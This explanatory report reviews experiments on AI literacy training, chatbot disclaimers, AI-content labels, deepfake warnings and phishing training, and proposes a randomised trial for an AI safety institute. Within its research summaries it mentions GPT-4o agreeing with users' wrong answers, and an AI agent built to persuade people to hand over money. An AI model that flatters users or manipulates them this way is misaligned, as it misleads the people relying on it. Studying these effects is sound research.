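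If a course on AI copies it too closely, officials who learn to prefer randomised trials may give too little weight to dangers that researchers cannot study that way, such as an AI-enabled attack on a country's power grid. Evidence about these dangers comes from controlled tests, accidents and expert judgement, so the course would also have to teach officials how to weigh those sources.

### A trial that an institute could run

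The judges' trial shows that random admission is practical even in a powerful institution. More people wanted places than the academy could train at once, so the researchers drew lots to decide who would go first. An AI safety institute with a popular course could do the same.

Suppose 800 officials who buy or approve AI systems apply for a course with 400 places. The institute draws lots, trains 400 in January and invites the rest to take the course in September. If several applicants work in the same office, it should draw lots for whole offices, because colleagues talk to each other, as the Brazilian tax officials evidently did with their mayors. Before the draw, it should publish what it will measure and how.

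In July, all 800 officials would receive six short offers from invented suppliers. Three describe adequately tested systems. The other three describe systems with serious faults, such as a medical chatbot tested only in English although a third of the patients speak another language. The officials approve each offer, reject it or send it back with questions. Graders who do not know which officials took the course then count how many faulty systems they approved and how many sound ones they rejected. If the course merely made officials suspicious, they would approve fewer faulty systems but reject more sound ones.

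Testing officials before the course would let the institute measure how much each one improved, but the test might also teach them what to look for. If a lottery decides who takes the course, the institute can skip this test, since the officials who get a place and those who don't should be similar at the start.

A check of real decisions should accompany the exercise. The graders could read the contracts that both groups signed between February and August and record whether each requires independent test results and allows the agency to stop using the system. Some officials will not have bought anything in that time, so this measure needs more participants than the exercise does.

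A trial needs many participants to detect a modest effect. If 30 percent of untrained officials ask for independent tests and the course raises this to 40 percent, the institute needs about 350 officials in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 60 percent of those admitted attend, the average difference shrinks to 6 points and the institute needs about 950 in each group. Drawing lots for whole offices rather than individuals raises the number further. The British course, which reached over 400 civil servants, would have been just large enough in the first case, if about as many others had been willing to wait for a later course. Smaller institutes in several countries could run the same course and exercise and combine their results.

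The trial would cost little compared with the course, since the institute would be training these people anyway. The main expenses would be writing the six offers and paying the graders. The officials on the waiting list would wait a few months longer for training, but their September course could be better if the July results show which faults the first group still missed.

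## Does teaching people about AI change how they use it?

Pakistani judges used their chatbot far more after a course on it, but the researchers did not test whether the judges noticed its mistakes. Other researchers have tested this by giving people wrong advice on purpose. Their experiments suggest that lessons can make people more suspicious of AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

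### Two ways to be wrong

To measure how well people use AI advice, researchers give participants questions with known answers, show them an AI system's recommendations and record whether they follow the advice. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses the term "appropriate reliance" for following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when the AI is wrong.

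Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user takes a course on its limits. For simplicity, assume that if the user rejects a correct answer, they get the question wrong, and if they reject an incorrect answer, they get it right.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 90% of 80 = 72 | 75% of 80 = 60 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 60% of 20 = 12 | 70% of 20 = 14 |
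| Correct answers | 84 | 74 |

The user now gets ten fewer questions right, because under-reliance rose from 10 to 25 percent while over-reliance fell from 40 to 30 percent. Someone who followed all the advice without thinking would have scored 80. The organisers could still truthfully report that over-reliance fell.

The course did harm because most of the AI system's advice was right. With this system, each extra percentage point of under-reliance means 0.8 fewer correct answers, while each point less of over-reliance means only 0.2 more. The same changes in reliance would have helped if the system had been right less than 40 percent of the time.

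The course could also reduce harm overall if following wrong advice does more than six times as much harm as rejecting right advice, because the user follows two fewer wrong answers after the course but rejects 12 more right ones. That may be true when the advice is about a drug dose, but it probably isn't when the user wants help with a letter about parking permits.

### What the trial of trained doctors tested

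*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers, so the trial did not test the effect of training. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

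The researchers randomly chose 22 of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

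The trial randomly assigned which doctors saw the AI's errors, but all of them had been trained. Its registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists training as a condition of entry. The result suggests that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. Because there was no untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

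The 14-point difference also overstates how much the errors misled doctors. A doctor who rejected all three wrong recommendations still had to solve those cases without useful advice, while the comparison group had ChatGPT's own recommendations. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled and how much from lacking help.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried another way to protect trained doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. A random half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three other AI models' assessments. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The training had evidently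 left room for improvement, but everyone in this trial had taken it too, so the trial could not test whether the training itself helped.

### Short lessons

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes two older experiments that gave some reason for optimism. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people followed wrong advice less often after reading a short text explaining that an AI system does worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reduced both kinds of error with a five-minute text. Puppart and Aru point out that such experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot.

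Their own experiment, with ChatGPT, was less successful. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The longer text took about four minutes to read. The students then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

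| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right advice | 19% | 37% |
| Followed advice overall | 68% | 56% |

The increase in rejected right advice is statistically significant, but the decrease in over-reliance is not. With so few students, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in over-reliance of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so such a text could still reduce it. The experiment shows the trade-off from the worked example in real people, who followed less advice, both right and wrong.

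Rejecting wrong advice also helped the students much less than assumed in the worked example. When they rejected a wrong recommendation, they found the right answer only about a third of the time, hardly better than guessing among the four remaining options. Teaching people to doubt a chatbot therefore does little to help those who cannot solve the problem without it.

A lesson on particular uses of AI can have a more selective effect, discouraging riskier uses but not others. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched a short animation about asking it health questions, another saw a series of images, and a third saw neither. On a five-point scale, their average intention to ask questions that would normally need a clinician's interpretation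 was 2.4 after the animation, 2.7 after the images and 3.1 in the comparison group. Their intention to ask less risky questions did not change.

A safety institute should want this pattern, since people became more careful where mistakes are most dangerous. But the trial measured only intentions, and someone with chest pain at two in the morning may well still ask ChatGPT.

Lessons can also teach people to ask better questions. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by how useful they would be in an emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. The more wrong items people included at the start, the more wrong items GPT-4o recommended.

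All participants in the experiment watched a video about AI and sycophancy. About half, chosen at random, also watched a video that taught them to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. The others got general tips on prompting. GPT-4o was much less likely to repeat a wrong item in exactly the position where the user had put it if the user had seen the second video. However, it carried over as many of these users' errors overall as it did for the other group, and their final rankings were no more accurate. Because both groups had learned about sycophancy, the experiment does not show what either lesson achieves compared with none.

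The largest of these experiments to measure people's behaviour tested whether a lesson could help them resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 American adults either watched a video on the history of AI or played the part of a language model in training. The players guessed the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the replies that would earn the highest reward. An AI agent then tried to persuade each participant to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it was promoting.

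The players had 42 percent lower odds of giving in. If 50 of 100 people in the comparison group had given in, that would mean about 37 of 100 players. The effect barely reached statistical significance. Fewer players also gave in to the appeal for charity, so the game may have taught people to resist AI agents in general rather than to recognise a bad request. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the agent without a cause, which could be a sign of better judgement. But these averages leave out everybody who refused, so they are a weak basis for comparing the groups.

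### Seeing the system fail

Many lessons tell people that chatbots make mistakes. Using an unreliable chatbot might teach them more, but only if they find out that its answers were wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers measured how often people followed the assistant in the fifth.

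| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each conversation | Followed it 67% of the time | Followed it 21% of the time |
| People never saw the correct answers | Followed it 38% of the time | Followed it 48% of the time |

Without feedback, people did not learn to tell the two chatbots apart. After four conversations, those whose chatbot was always wrong were as easy to persuade as those whose chatbot was always right. Most ordinary use also comes without feedback. An official who accepts a wrong summary of a report, for example, seldom finds out.

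Even with feedback, people mainly learned to distrust the assistant. Their reliance was high from the start and fell when they saw it fail, but did not grow much when it kept being right. Distrust was the right lesson about an assistant that was always wrong, but a real chatbot is right most of the time, so people who have just watched it fail may become too suspicious. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites older research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err. The same overview cites a 2003 study in which people were better at avoiding both too much and too little trust if they also learned what sort of mistakes a system makes.

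A good course should therefore show people both where a system works and where it fails. An instructor could have officials check 20 AI-written summaries, 16 of them accurate, and tell them after each one whether it was accurate. If the four bad summaries all leave out an exception in a legal text, participants will learn to look for exceptions. Participants who see only the four bad ones may conclude that AI-written summaries are useless.

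### Practice on real tasks

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how chatbots generate text and why they fail, discussed bad answers, and practised improving prompts. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information.

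Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52 percent of the bad prompts, compared with 67 percent for pupils who did not. When they accepted a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, about twice as often as the other pupils. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. The workshop group's final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

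These results are encouraging because the pupils became more careful mainly where the prompt was bad, and because they had not practised the science problems in the workshop. But the school timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Also, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If they were weaker or less motivated than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

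A randomised trial of the course for Pakistani judges provides evidence of a similar effect. The course combined practice on the judges' daily work with warnings from the lecturers, and it changed both how often they used the chatbot and what they used it for. The trial cannot separate the effect of the practice from that of the warnings.

Practising with an AI system on their own tasks does not necessarily prepare people for how others will use it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, trained 87 university educators, who then built and tested chatbots for their own work. They analysed more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half and found that the educators' tests did not match how people later used the chatbots. A tax office that has its own staff test a chatbot for taxpayers would run the same risk, because staff know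 which form to ask about and taxpayers may not.

Knowing the subject probably matters as much as knowing about AI. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who knew that AI could be wrong accepted the risk and relied on it anyway. The study recommends that students learn the subject before they work with AI, because otherwise they have nothing to base their judgement on.

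*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with 27 radiologists that points the same way. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only 20 percent when it suggested the wrong one. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent. Long experience gave considerable but incomplete protection.

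Some evidence also suggests that people differ in how well they use chatbots, regardless of their general ability. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a chatbot or with traditional materials. The gains depended on how well people could get useful answers from the chatbot, filter them and check them. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted the gains. Anand and Idan recommend short training in these skills, but they did not randomly assign anyone to such training, so it is unclear how well the skills can be taught.

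### Changing the chatbot instead

If lessons mostly shift people between two kinds of error, it may be better to change what the chatbot shows them. Bo and colleagues tested three ways to do this with 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. In one version, the chatbot gave guidance but left people to work out its answer themselves. These participants relied on their own judgement more successfully but took much longer.

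The other two versions used a disclaimer and highlighted uncertain words. Over-reliance fell, but people generally made less use of good advice too. The Estonian experiment had the same trade-off, although nobody here had taken a lesson.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a chatbot that gave reasons for its answer when a user had little trust in it, and reasons against the answer when a user trusted it a lot. The under-reliance rate fell from 65 to 44 percent among users with low trust, and the over-reliance rate fell from 56 to 42 percent among those with high trust.

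Teachers could adapt AI courses to how much each participant already trusts the tools. An official who pastes every chatbot answer into a briefing needs to see where chatbots fail, while a colleague who refuses to use them needs to see what they do well. A single lesson on the dangers of AI may help the first official but make the second more reluctant. A short test before the course would show which group each participant belongs to.

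### Knowing more, feeling surer, using it better

The experiments measured different things, and a programme can succeed on one and fail on another.

| | Knowledge | Trust or confidence | Quality of use | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Students felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but hardly more about its limits | No clear change in confidence | More right advice rejected, no clear fall in over-reliance | Same session |
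| Koyuturk and colleagues | Not compared | Not compared | Less copying of errors by the chatbot, same final accuracy | After the lesson |
| Fan and colleagues | Participants rated their own AI literacy higher | Trust fell in both groups | Fewer people persuaded, including by the charity | Same session |
| Australian health trial | Higher | Lower trust | Intentions only | Survey |
| Clerc and colleagues | Pupils' views of AI changed little | Little change | More follow-up questions, slightly better answers | Two days later |

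In the French school, the pupils' behaviour improved even though their answers to a questionnaire about AI hardly changed, and their scores did not predict how well they used the chatbot. The Estonian students said that they had learned something, but they rejected more good advice. A survey at the end of a course would therefore have underrated the French workshop and overrated the Estonian text. Much training is not evaluated beyond this point. Xiao and colleagues note that the evidence on AI training for educators rests largely on participants' own accounts, knowledge tests and interviews.

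Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people better at judging themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had decided well. Confidence at the end of a course is therefore a poor sign that participants will use AI carefully.

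Trying harder to be accurate helps people who use AI only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually got the questions wrong. People who could ask the model answered 9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27 percent for those who worked without AI. Paying people for accuracy raised the 9 percent to 16. A manager who tells staff to be careful, or even rewards them for it, would probably also see only a partial improvement.

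### Does knowledge make people use AI less?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in seven studies that people who know less about AI are generally keener to use it. Governments often hope for the opposite, that AI literacy will lead more people to use AI.

In one of the studies, 234 American students took a 25-question test on AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to handing in its text unchanged. Each additional correct answer went with a willingness score 0.05 points lower, so a student with ten more correct answers was about half a point less willing. Other studies found the same link with people's reported use over the previous six months, and across 27 countries.

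Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. People who do not know how a chatbot produces a love poem are more likely to find it magical, which makes them want to use it. People with lower AI literacy were more drawn to AI even though they considered it less capable and feared it more than people with higher literacy did.

The link reversed for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion. People with higher AI literacy were more willing to let AI do those tasks.

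This suggests that a course could reduce some uses of AI and increase others. If people stop asking a chatbot for emotional support and start using it to sort data, a survey of only how often they use AI might show no change. If total use falls, participants may have given up only the uses that served them badly.

But Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy rather than teaching it, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether courses have the same effect. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in ways that no course can produce. The randomised evidence from Pakistan suggests the opposite effect, since training made senior officials more willing to adopt AI and led judges to use it more. Those courses taught people what to use AI for, whereas Tully and colleagues' tests mainly covered how it works and its limits.

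*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) takes the middle position that literacy directs the use of AI towards checking and critical evaluation rather than reducing it. This is plausible and fits the French workshop, but the study presents it as part of its theoretical framework, not as a trial result. The Estonian students, at least, followed less advice but were no better at choosing which advice to follow.

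### How long the effects last

Nobody has shown that a lesson about AI still reduces over-reliance months later. Fan and colleagues, and Puppart and Aru, tested people in the same session as the lesson, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. The longest good record, 40 weeks of visits logged by the Pakistani judges' chatbot, measures only how much the judges used it.

Research on a related skill, telling true claims from false ones, suggests that the effects of teaching may fade. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), people in three countries received corrections of false claims from a chatbot, a fixed text or a set of links. The chatbot improved this skill the most, but a week later, without help, none of the three groups had kept its advantage.

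In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged claims much better while they could talk to an AI model, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks, despite more practice. Both studies used AI to teach people about the news rather than about AI itself. Still, they show that people can do very well in a session and learn little from it.

An institute could cheaply find out how long the effects of a lesson last. One, three and six months after the lesson, it could ask participants and a comparison group to find the mistakes in a few AI-written answers.

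### Better models make the problem harder

Many of these experiments used GPT-4o or models of similar age, and the researchers often made half the advice wrong. Current systems make far fewer mistakes on many tasks. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI system for diagnosing lung tissue was wrong in 120 (2.3 percent) of the 5,264 cases that pathologists reviewed with its help.

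At that rate, if general distrust raised under-reliance by one percentage point, it would have to lower over-reliance by about 42 points to make up for the lost correct answers. The Estonian text raised under-reliance by 18 points, so it would have led to fewer correct answers overall even if it had eliminated over-reliance completely. It could have been beneficial only if the rare errors were far more harmful than the rejection of good advice.

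The exact percentages from older experiments are therefore a poor guide to today's systems. But the trade-off still applies, and people still make both errors. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that doctors also trusted wrong answers and distrusted right ones from newer models, though less often when the model worked as an agent than when it only reasoned. The second trial by Qazi and colleagues also found room for improvement with ChatGPT-5.1, but half the cases in the trial contained errors, many more than a doctor would normally see.

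Rare errors also make it harder to learn from experience. Someone who practises on ten answers from a system that is wrong 20 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the system is wrong 2.3 percent of the time, the chance is about 21 percent, and the person still has to recognise the mistake. Most participants would therefore see only correct answers, which could make them trust the system more. The radiologists who did so badly with wrong suggestions had first seen ten correct ones.

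Instructors can no longer count on a chatbot to make an obvious mistake during a class. They need a collection of real failures, preferably from tasks that participants do at work, mixed with enough correct answers that participants can't do well by rejecting everything. AI safety institutes are well placed to supply these failures because they look for them routinely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly proposes giving the public plain reports on how a model is likely to behave, since few people can tell what a benchmark score of 85 percent means for their own questions.

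## Do warnings and mass campaigns change behaviour?

Most people will never take a course on AI, but a government can still reach them with a warning when they use a chatbot or watch a video, or with a campaign on television and social media. Although both cost little per person, people have only a few seconds to take in the message and can easily ignore it.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. In Bo and colleagues' experiment with logic problems, a disclaimer reduced over-reliance but also made people use good advice less. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) compared disclaimers on AI-generated information with those in two other fields. Participants trusted the AI information least, but their average trust in it was still above the midpoint of the scale. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence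 in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits.

People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, but a label can have little effect even when people remember it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI, although nearly 98 percent of the second group remembered the label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. This makes sense because an argument can be good even if a machine wrote it, but people who know it is meant to persuade them have a reason to look for what it leaves out.

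### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels on AI-generated pictures have a clearer effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in what the pictures implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This put the typical viewer of a labelled post at about the 40th percentile of belief among people who saw no label. The effects on whether people said they would share the post were somewhat weaker.

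The wording of a label also matters. A label can describe how a picture was made ("AI-generated") or warn that it may mislead. According to the research review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds reduce belief in misleading posts, but warnings discourage sharing more effectively.

Labels also affect how people judge the content around them. The same review describes an experiment in which labels made people more sceptical of true claims shown with an AI-generated picture, and more willing to believe false claims shown with a human-made one. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that labelling a headline this way lowers trust in it, even when the headline is true or a person wrote it, because readers assume that AI did all the work. Platforms will also miss some AI-generated content, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine.

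Labelling AI content may also disadvantage honest creators. Users generally want platforms to label it, but *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which labelled posts got less engagement. Fraudsters already had no reason to disclose their use of AI, and lower engagement gives creators who depend on an audience a reason not to disclose theirs.

### Notices that a video is fake

A notice that a particular video is fake gives viewers a much better reason to ignore it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested whether viewers do ignore a video after such a notice. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made fake of someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Clark and Lewandowsky made their own so that no participant could have seen them before.

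In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret, in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and explained their answer.

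The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who saw the deepfake after a warning gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Of the warned viewers, 53 percent thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12 percent of the control group. Among the 52 warned viewers who said they believed the video was fake, the share was about the same, at 54 percent.

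The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a genuine recording and a vaguer warning, which only asked viewers to be aware that deepfakes exist.

| Warning before the video | Convinced of guilt by the deepfake | Convinced of guilt by the genuine recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% |
| Deepfakes exist | 62% | 82% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47% | 66% |

In the control group, 10 percent thought Carter was guilty because of what they had seen. A perfect warning would therefore have cut the figure from 86 percent to about 10 percent. The specific warning cut it to 47 percent, which removed about half of the deepfake's influence. That is a large effect for two or three sentences of text, but a politician could still be harmed if almost half the viewers believed the accusation.

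The vague warning also led people to rate Carter as less guilty, even when the recording was genuine, although it did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings for this reason. Wrongly flagging the genuine recording as a deepfake reduced the share of people it convinced from 90 to 66 percent, so a corrupt official would benefit from persuading a platform to flag a genuine video.

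In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The specific warning reduced the share who were convinced by the video from 88 to 56 percent.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, because they were judging a fictional person from a fake video within a fictional story. Participants also had almost no other information about Carter and lost nothing by being wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a fake video still has some influence after a warning than of how much influence it would have in an election.

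*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same pattern. In it, 2,500 people in Britain read a briefing on a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accuses a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not eliminate it. Even when viewers saw the warning and a voiceover told them that the witness had convictions for fraud, the video kept about half its effect. The warning filled the screen for at least five seconds, so a small label in a busy feed would probably have less effect.

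A full explanation may work better than a notice. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave people false memories of political scandals and in some cases reduced their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. After the researchers explained the deception, a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on their beliefs or memories. However, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which ordinary fact-checks did not fully repair the reputational damage. Experiment participants also have to read the explanation, while people who see a deepfake online may never see a correction.

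### Learning to spot a fake

Platforms can only label fakes they know about, so people sometimes have to recognise fakes themselves. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, used a short video and practice questions to train 524 adults to recognise AI-generated faces. They randomly assigned participants to general training, which covered five image generators, or to training on only the generator whose images they would see in the test.

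| Faces shown one at a time | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% to 68% correct | 58% to 68% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% to 81% | 89% to 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% to 76% | 82% to 94% |

General training helped with the older generator but not with GPT-5, and it made people worse at judging images from Stable Diffusion, probably because they had learned to look for flaws that those images do not have. Training on the specific generator that made the images worked well, but people who see a suspicious profile picture do not know whether a generator made it, or which one. A public campaign would have to rely on general training or keep updating its lessons as new generators appear.

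The gains lasted unusually long. When 342 participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not declined significantly. In most studies of lessons on chatbots, people were tested the same day or within a few days. However, the follow-up test reused earlier images alongside new ones, and the third of participants who did not return may have forgotten more. The study also had no untrained group, so practice with the test may account for part of the original gain.

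Training can also make people suspicious of real pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training made people almost 20 percentage points better at recognising fake faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 faces someone sees online are fake. After this training, they would catch about two more fakes but wrongly doubt roughly 50 more real faces. Chatbot advice involves the same trade-off, which gets worse as fakes become rarer.

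It may be avoidable. Kamali and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts half an hour of training with an expert, who showed them AI-generated images and real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression errors. The analysts judged 40 images before the training and 40 afterwards. Half the analysts saw one set first, and the rest saw the other set first.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 points overall and by 14 points on real photographs. Those figures are probably wrong, because they come from a term in the statistical model that reflects how much easier one set of images was than the other. Averaging the two groups' results before and after training gives a gain of 5 or 6 points overall, with about 8 on AI-generated images and 3 on real photographs. This is still a good result, because the analysts caught more fakes without raising more false alarms.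 But they took the second test straight after the training, and few members of the public will get half an hour with an expert.

All these lessons were about still images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) warns that the lessons may not help with video or audio and could give people a false sense of security. Learning to check for misshapen ears doesn't prepare someone for a phone call in a grandchild's cloned voice. It may be wiser to teach people to hang up and call back on a number they know, because this works however good the fake is.

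### Phishing training at a health system

Employers have spent about 20 years trying to teach a similar habit. Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password, and many organisations send their staff harmless imitations. Staff who click on the link in an imitation see a short lesson.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American health system. The health system randomly divided the staff into five groups, and each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, employees who clicked received a lesson. Depending on the group, the lesson was either general or about that particular email, and was either a page to read or a set of interactive questions. Employees in the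 fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

On average, employees in the training groups clicked roughly 12 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for those who received no lessons, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more with the choice of email. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

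The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely than those who did not to fall for a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The lessons also reached only people who clicked on an email, and many of the others clicked on a different one later.

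The staff also had to take a security course every year. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The health system did not assign the timing at random, but a strong effect that faded over the year should have shown up in this comparison.

Ho and colleagues also cite a 15-month experiment with 14,000 employees of another organisation, in which the training had no benefit and may have done harm. Lain (2024) concluded in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that such training works mainly by reminding people of the threat, because they rarely read the lessons. If so, a monthly one-line reminder may achieve as much as a course. The kind of habit taught may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 trial in which mindfulness training protected people from a fake email ten days later better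 than training in rules did.

A campaign about AI would face a harder version of the same problem, because a government has to interest people who do not know that they have made a mistake. The hospital could show the lesson to people who had just made one.

### What health campaigns achieve

Public health agencies have long run campaigns that people are free to ignore. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* (Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues, 2004) combined the results of 48 American campaigns with 168,362 respondents. All the campaigns used mass media, and all the evaluations measured behaviour.

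On average, the campaigns changed the behaviour of about 8 percent of the population in the short term. The Communication Initiative's summary of the study breaks this down by type:

| Type of campaign | Average change in the share of people with the desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| With messages about enforcement, such as fines | 17 points |
| Taking up a new behaviour, no enforcement | 5 points |
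| Preventing a bad behaviour | 3 points |
| Stopping a bad behaviour, no enforcement | 3 points |

The true averages may be lower, since Snyder and colleagues included only published studies and researchers are less likely to publish failures.

Enforcement made the largest difference. Seat belt campaigns, which often came with fines, had the strongest effect of any topic, and campaigns for cancer screening and safer sex had the weakest. The study did not test whether a simple action is easier to promote than a lasting habit. An action that people seldom have to take is not necessarily easy to promote, since screening appointments are rare but people have to put on a seat belt on every trip.

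Practical help also makes campaigns work better. According to The Community Guide's *New Publications Show Health Communication Works*, campaigns can change behaviour when organisers also hand out free or discounted products, such as bicycle helmets. For AI fraud, the equivalent might be a free number people can call to check whether their bank really phoned them.

Most advice about AI resembles the weaker campaigns, because nobody will fine a student for believing a chatbot and the advice often asks people to give up something convenient. Enforcement is more realistic at work. For example, a court could penalise lawyers who submit citations invented by a chatbot, and a campaign could tell all lawyers about the penalty.

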